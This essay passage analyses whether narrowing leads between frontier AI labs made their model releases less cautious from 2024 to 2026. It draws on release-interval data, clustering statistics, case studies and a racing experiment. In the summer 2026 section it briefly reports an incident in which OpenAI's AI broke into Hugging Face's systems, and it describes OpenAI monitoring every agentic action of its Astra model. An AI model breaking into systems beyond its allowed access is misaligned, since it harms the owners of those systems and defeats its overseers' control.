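| Narrowing, Feb 2024–Feb 2025 | 0.3 to 7.5 | 103 / 116 | Average transparency score rises from 37 to 58 |
| Spring and summer 2025 | 1.7 to 3.1 | 52 / 55 | Some OpenAI tests get only days; Google's model card is late |
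| Nov–Dec 2025 | 2.0 to 2.8 | 52 / 55 | OpenAI declares a "code red" |
| Feb–May 2026 | 1.2 to 5.8 | 35 / 29 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview |
| Summer 2026 | 0.8 | 56 / 39 (across August) | OpenAI pauses some training; the government restricts two models |
| Sep–Nov 2026 | 0 to 5 | 25 / 23 | Google gives two models to selected users first; Anthropic delays its next generation |

OpenAI and Anthropic both halved the time between their releases between 2024 and 2025, even though the median lead at release hardly changed. This is evidence against narrow leads driving the pace. Segreto attributes part of the speedup to a one-time switch from saving everything for a yearly flagship to releasing smaller updates.

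Across the whole industry, the average interval between releases fell even more sharply, from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in the first half of 2026. Segreto points out that much of that drop comes from new labs joining the count. The count also has at least one gap, since it lists no Meta releases after April 2025 and so omits Muse Spark.

Counting only flagships, however, OpenAI's releases slowed in the months when Anthropic drew level with it. GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came 56, 28 and 49 days after their predecessors, an average of 44 days. The next three, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took 77, 56 and 75 days, an average of 69. OpenAI released cheaper models during the longer gaps.

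### Do releases cluster more than chance would produce?

Rival labs have released models on the same day several times. Anthropic introduced the first Claude on March 14, 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out on February 5, 2026. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, as Schoon (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol & Luna both launch today*. Labs that release often will sometimes launch on the same day by chance, so these dates alone don't show that the labs were racing.

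Epoch AI's release dates make it possible to estimate how often. From January 2025 to July 2026, the calculation for the top three labs goes like this:

1. Count the days on which each lab released at least one model. OpenAI had 16, Anthropic 13 and Google 17.
2. Count every possible pair of releases from different labs: 16 × 13 + 16 × 17 + 13 × 17 = 701.
3. Labs released on weekdays, and the period had 413 of them. If the dates were random, each pair would have a 1 in 413 chance of falling on the same day, so the expected number of same-day pairs is 701/413, or 1.7.
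4. Compare this with the actual number, which is 2. Besides February 5, there was August 5, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released two open-weight models.

The same method works for releases a few days apart. The right half of the table applies it to 13 known releases from September 1 to November 18, 2026.

| Pairs of releases from different labs | Expected, Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | Actual | Expected, Sep–Nov 2026 | Actual |
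|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same day | 1.7 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Within 3 days | 8.5 | 10 | 4.9 | 9 |
| Within 7 days | 18.1 | 18 | 10.1 | 12 |

For the first 19 months, the results are almost exactly what chance would produce. A few labs might still have timed a few launches against each other, because the test can't detect an effect that small. In autumn 2026, nine pairs of launches fell within three days of each other, nearly twice as many as expected. This is only weak evidence that labs were timing their launches, because chance alone would produce nine or more pairs at least 6% of the time, and the period was chosen for testing because it already looked crowded.

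The most crowded week for releases was the first week of September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta and Google released models on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday, according to IT之家, citing CNBC. At their earlier 2026 release rates, all four labs would release within three working days of each other by chance about once in 25 years. The timing probably wasn't a coincidence, although finding one such week is less surprising than that figure suggests, because many other groups of labs could have produced a similar cluster.

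The September releases could have clustered even if the labs weren't reacting to each other. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that everyone was releasing faster, partly because people were back from their summer holidays. OpenAI had also held Astra back in August while it added safeguards, and delays like that can push several releases into the same month.

Fable 5.1 came out first that week and led the ECI for two days before Astra passed it.

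Google's burst of releases that autumn also had a precedent in spring 2025. 字母榜's *50天推出4款模型，谷歌想当“造物主”了？* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models in less than 50 days, and Epoch AI's table lists four Gemini releases in the 49 days between April 17 and June 5, 2025.

Even deliberate clustering of launches wouldn't show that labs had become careless. A lab with a finished and tested model can wait a few days to spoil a rival's launch, or bring an announcement forward, without skipping any tests. The timing would matter only if the lab moved the launch to before its tests were done, which we can't tell from launch dates.

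### OpenAI's "code red"

Google took first place with Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) credits that release with starting a flurry of others. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo that soon leaked, telling staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, such as advertising. On December 11, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and the Pro version retook first place by 2 points.

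This is the clearest case of a leading lab changing its plans because a rival had passed it. It is much less clear that GPT-5.2 came out early. It followed Gemini 3 Pro by 23 days. If OpenAI's 2025 releases had come at random times, 52 days apart on average, there would have been about a 36% chance of a release in the 23 days after any given date. GPT-5.2 also came only 28 days after GPT-5.1, but the next March, when OpenAI was already in first place, it again released a model 28 days after the previous one.

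OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.2 in the days after the memo. The memo could have affected how much longer staff spent testing and polishing a model that already existed, but there is no public figure for how long OpenAI tested it. The outside access the company reported was the same before and after the episode.

The memo therefore supports the economic models of effort better than the models of safety, because OpenAI increased its effort by postponing advertising and other products. A lab that can move staff from those projects has less need to shorten its safety tests.

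### Why did Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview?

Anthropic seems to have acted like the careful leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. Mythos Preview had a large lead in hacking ability, scoring 8 points higher on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's best standard model on April 7. That is almost seven months of progress at the general index's usual rate.

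That lead shrank to 3 points when GPT-5.5 came out 16 days later, but Anthropic kept ordinary customers waiting another 47 days for a model of that class. If the lead had been the main reason for the restriction, Anthropic should have been tempted to end the restriction when the lead shrank.

Danger is a better explanation for the decision, and it would apply even to a lab with no lead. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model a lab that must choose when to release an AI that can find software flaws. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch, and write an exploit.

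If the lab gives both sides the new AI at once, both speed up, but attackers still have fewer steps to complete. If the lab gives it to defenders first, they can work with it while attackers still have the old one. The lab weighs this benefit against what it loses by delaying general release, and in the model it does best by giving defenders early access for a time. Landolt and colleagues estimated the AI's abilities by questioning a panel of language models, so their exact numbers deserve little weight.

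They also report that Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. This was a direct benefit of waiting to release the model, regardless of the size of Anthropic's lead.

A rival can still end the defenders' head start by releasing an equally good model to everyone. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argued that the best hacking abilities were unlikely to stay with a few American labs for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. A lab that believes this has less reason to hold a model back for many months, but defenders still gain from a few weeks' head start.

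How labs released other models with strong hacking abilities depended on their safeguards as well as the danger:

| Model | Cybersecurity index | Release |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 160 | Open weights |
| GPT-5.5 | 162 | General release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 165 | Selected partners only |
| GPT-6 Astra | 171 | General release after extra security work |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 171 | General release, with some requests sent to weaker models |

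Opus 5.5 scored 6 points more than Mythos Preview, yet Anthropic sold it to everyone. According to Last Week in AI (2026), it passes cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic had thus partly replaced restricting access to a model with passing some requests to other models. A count of restricted models would include only the first precaution, so it would suggest that Anthropic had become less careful since April.

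### The slowdown of summer 2026

The top two labs were almost level in the summer of 2026, with their four best models within 1.5 points of each other in Epoch AI's September edition. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts almost no caution from either lab when the gap is that small.

OpenAI, by contrast, slowed the release of its Astra model. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*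 (2026) notes that OpenAI's own safety framework required it to slow down.

Eleven days later, OpenAI went further, reporting in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its research systems. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the added urgency to the early results for Astra and an incident in which its AI had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

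Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, collects several other possible explanations from that August. Labs might have wanted rules that would keep newcomers out, or to spend less before going public. They might have run out of computing power, or really have been afraid of their models.

The government had already restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and by August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release. This gave labs another reason to wait, since a lab that didn't know which models it would be allowed to sell had less to gain from hurrying. The race models leave this out, because in them competitors can always release what they have built.

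The slowdown was also smaller than some commentary suggested. The top three labs had about three release days a month from February to May, two in June and three in July. OpenAI and Anthropic did not release their next flagships until September, but Google kept releasing Flash models. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing its concerns, and in the meantime it moved most of the freed chips to other models.

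Fudenberg and Koh's model fits the summer's events better than Armstrong's because it allows evenly matched rivals to pause when the danger is high enough. But in their pacing pattern both firms hold back, whereas Anthropic released Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 on September 1. In its public explanation, OpenAI cited the danger and its own rules but didn't mention expecting Anthropic to stop too. The episode shows that a lab with a close rival can slow down, but not whether OpenAI hoped Anthropic would do the same.

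Competition may have affected how the pause ended. OpenAI released Astra two days after Fable 5.1 took first place. That timing is consistent with either a hurried response or a launch that OpenAI had planned for weeks.

### Has anyone tested the link directly?

No published study seems to have compared the size of AI labs' leads with how carefully they release their models. The closest is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which people played a laboratory game. Its introduction describes direct evidence on the subject as limited.

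Participants played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either "Safe" development, which moved them forward one step, or "Unsafe", which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know how long the race would be.

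The hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players took about the same risks whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, and their general taste for risk didn't predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people:

- If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds of a player doing so were about 80% higher.
- If both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26%.
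- If a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimates imply that each extra step of lead slightly raised the odds of another Unsafe choice.

The second result supports Armstrong and colleagues, since players took fewer risks with a wider lead. But it is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and loses significance when the analysis leaves out players' first moves. The third result points in the opposite direction. The strongest finding is that players copied their opponent's recklessness, which has more to do with the rival's behavior than with the size of the lead.

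An Unsafe player in the game risked only a personal setback, whereas a disaster at one AI lab could hurt everyone. A lab also has staff, regulators and customers who can object to a risky launch.

### Are followers less careful than leaders?

Comparing labs' safety ratings with their positions in the race gives a rough real-world test. This table lists each lab's safety score from the Future of Life Institute and how far the lab trailed the leader on the ECI in mid-July.

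| Lab | Points behind, 2025 | Safety score, 2025 | Points behind, 2026 | Safety score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.5 | 2.64 | 0 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 2.10 | 0.8 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.7 | 1.76 | 7.9 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 14.5 | 1.06 | 8.2 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.6 | 1.23 | 8.6 | 0.65 |

The capability and safety rankings match perfectly in 2026, with the strongest lab rated safest and the weakest rated least safe, but they did not match a year earlier. Anthropic then had the best safety score while ranking fourth in capability, and xAI had the second-worst safety score while almost level with the leader in capability. This weakens the 2026 evidence that followers cut corners.

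Changes within each lab are more informative than the rankings. Anthropic rose from fourth to first while its safety score hardly changed. Google fell much further behind, but its score improved. Only xAI both fell further behind and scored lower on safety, and it skipped the institute's survey that year. Differences in safety scores between labs seem to last longer than the labs' positions in the race, as we would expect if those differences came mainly from company culture and leadership.

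Google's behavior in autumn 2026 also goes against the prediction. Google was 12 points behind when it finished Gemini 4 Argon, so the prediction implies that it should have released the model to everyone at once. Google instead gave it first to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to Mills (2026) in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*.

The public waited 13 days for Argon, compared with 63 for a model of Mythos Preview's class. Google may have moved faster because it needed to catch up, or because defenders had already had months to use Mythos Preview. By then, other labs had also shown how to release such models with safeguards.

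Labs further behind do have worse records. DeepSeek and Mistral, for example, reported no dangerous-capability tests for their 2026 models. But these labs also have less money for testing, and weaker models may need fewer tests, so their position in the race isn't the only possible reason.

### What else could explain the pattern?

Between 2023 and 2026, leads became narrower than GPT-4's, labs released more often, models became more dangerous, and governments began to set rules. Any two of these trends will appear related if we compare the start of the period with the end, even if neither affects the other.

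The growing danger of AI models has probably hidden some of the effect of competition, because a lab that feels pressure to hurry may still add safeguards when its models can do more harm. California's disclosure law and the government's restrictions in summer 2026 also make that effect harder to see, so better behavior in 2026 can't show that labs were unaffected by competition.

More frequent releases also make leads look narrower. Suppose two labs are equally good and both improve by 14 points a year. If each releases a model every 103 days, as OpenAI did in 2024, one lab's public model can be up to 4 points behind the other's just because it is older. If each releases every 35 days, the largest possible difference is 1.3 points. An observer might mistake this effect for evidence that narrow leads cause more frequent releases.

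Short leads could weaken the incentive to race. In Gan's model, removing the contest to win a prize by being first eliminates more than 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and coordinated labs. If labs shared their findings freely, so that being first brought no special advantage, they would slow to the coordinated pace. Real labs are far from this, because they keep some research private and publish the rest late. But an eight-day lead is still worth less than a year-long one, so a lab has less reason to take a serious risk for it.

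### The predictions, one by one

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The leader takes less care as a rival closes in | Weakly supported up to 2025, contradicted in 2026 |
| A wider lead makes the leader less willing to wait | Untested |
| Followers take less care than leaders | Contradicted among the top three, weakly supported for labs further behind |
| The leader responds to news about rivals | Supported for effort, untested for caution |
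| Close races do more damage when progress is predictable | Untested |
| Work speeds up when labs draw level | Weakly supported |

The main support for the first prediction is the fall in OpenAI's testing time between GPT-4 and April 2025. In later releases, outside testers didn't get measurably more time when the lead was wider. OpenAI reported two to three weeks of outside testing for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, when its leads were 2.4, 3.1 and 5.8 points. A range that broad would not show a change of a few days.

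A fair test of the second prediction would compare a leader's choices between waiting and racing when its lead varied but the danger was similar. Mythos Preview doesn't provide that test, because Anthropic restricted it when both its cybersecurity lead and the danger were unusually large. OpenAI's pause in August and Anthropic's delays in November fit the idea that close rivals are willing to wait, but in both cases the labs also had new safety concerns.

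OpenAI's code red is good evidence that labs respond to visible news about rivals. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader cuts its precautions when it sees a rival catching up, and there is no sign that OpenAI did so. It would be even harder to show that labs ignore strong models they can't see, because outsiders rarely know what a lab believed about its competitors.

Only one case suggests that predictable progress affects how cautiously labs release models. Testing time fell in early 2025, when several labs had learned to improve reasoning models by adding compute to a known method. Emery-Xu and colleagues would expect a close race to be most dangerous under those conditions. But nobody has measured how predictable progress seemed to the labs, then or later, so any result could be made to fit their theory.

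The last prediction best fits autumn 2026, when first place changed hands repeatedly and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together released a model about every six days, twice their earlier rate. It fits 2024 and 2025 less well, because the pace doubled then although leads hadn't narrowed. The number of releases is also a poor measure of work, since a lab can divide the same progress into more models. The release record therefore can't show whether the leader works harder, as Harris and Vickers expected, or the follower does, as Lerner found for disk drives. 刘 (2026) reported in *谷歌六周连发三款大模型，压力给到OpenAI* on November 13 that many users thought OpenAI had fallen behind Google. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra four days later, but it must have begun work on the model long before those complaints.
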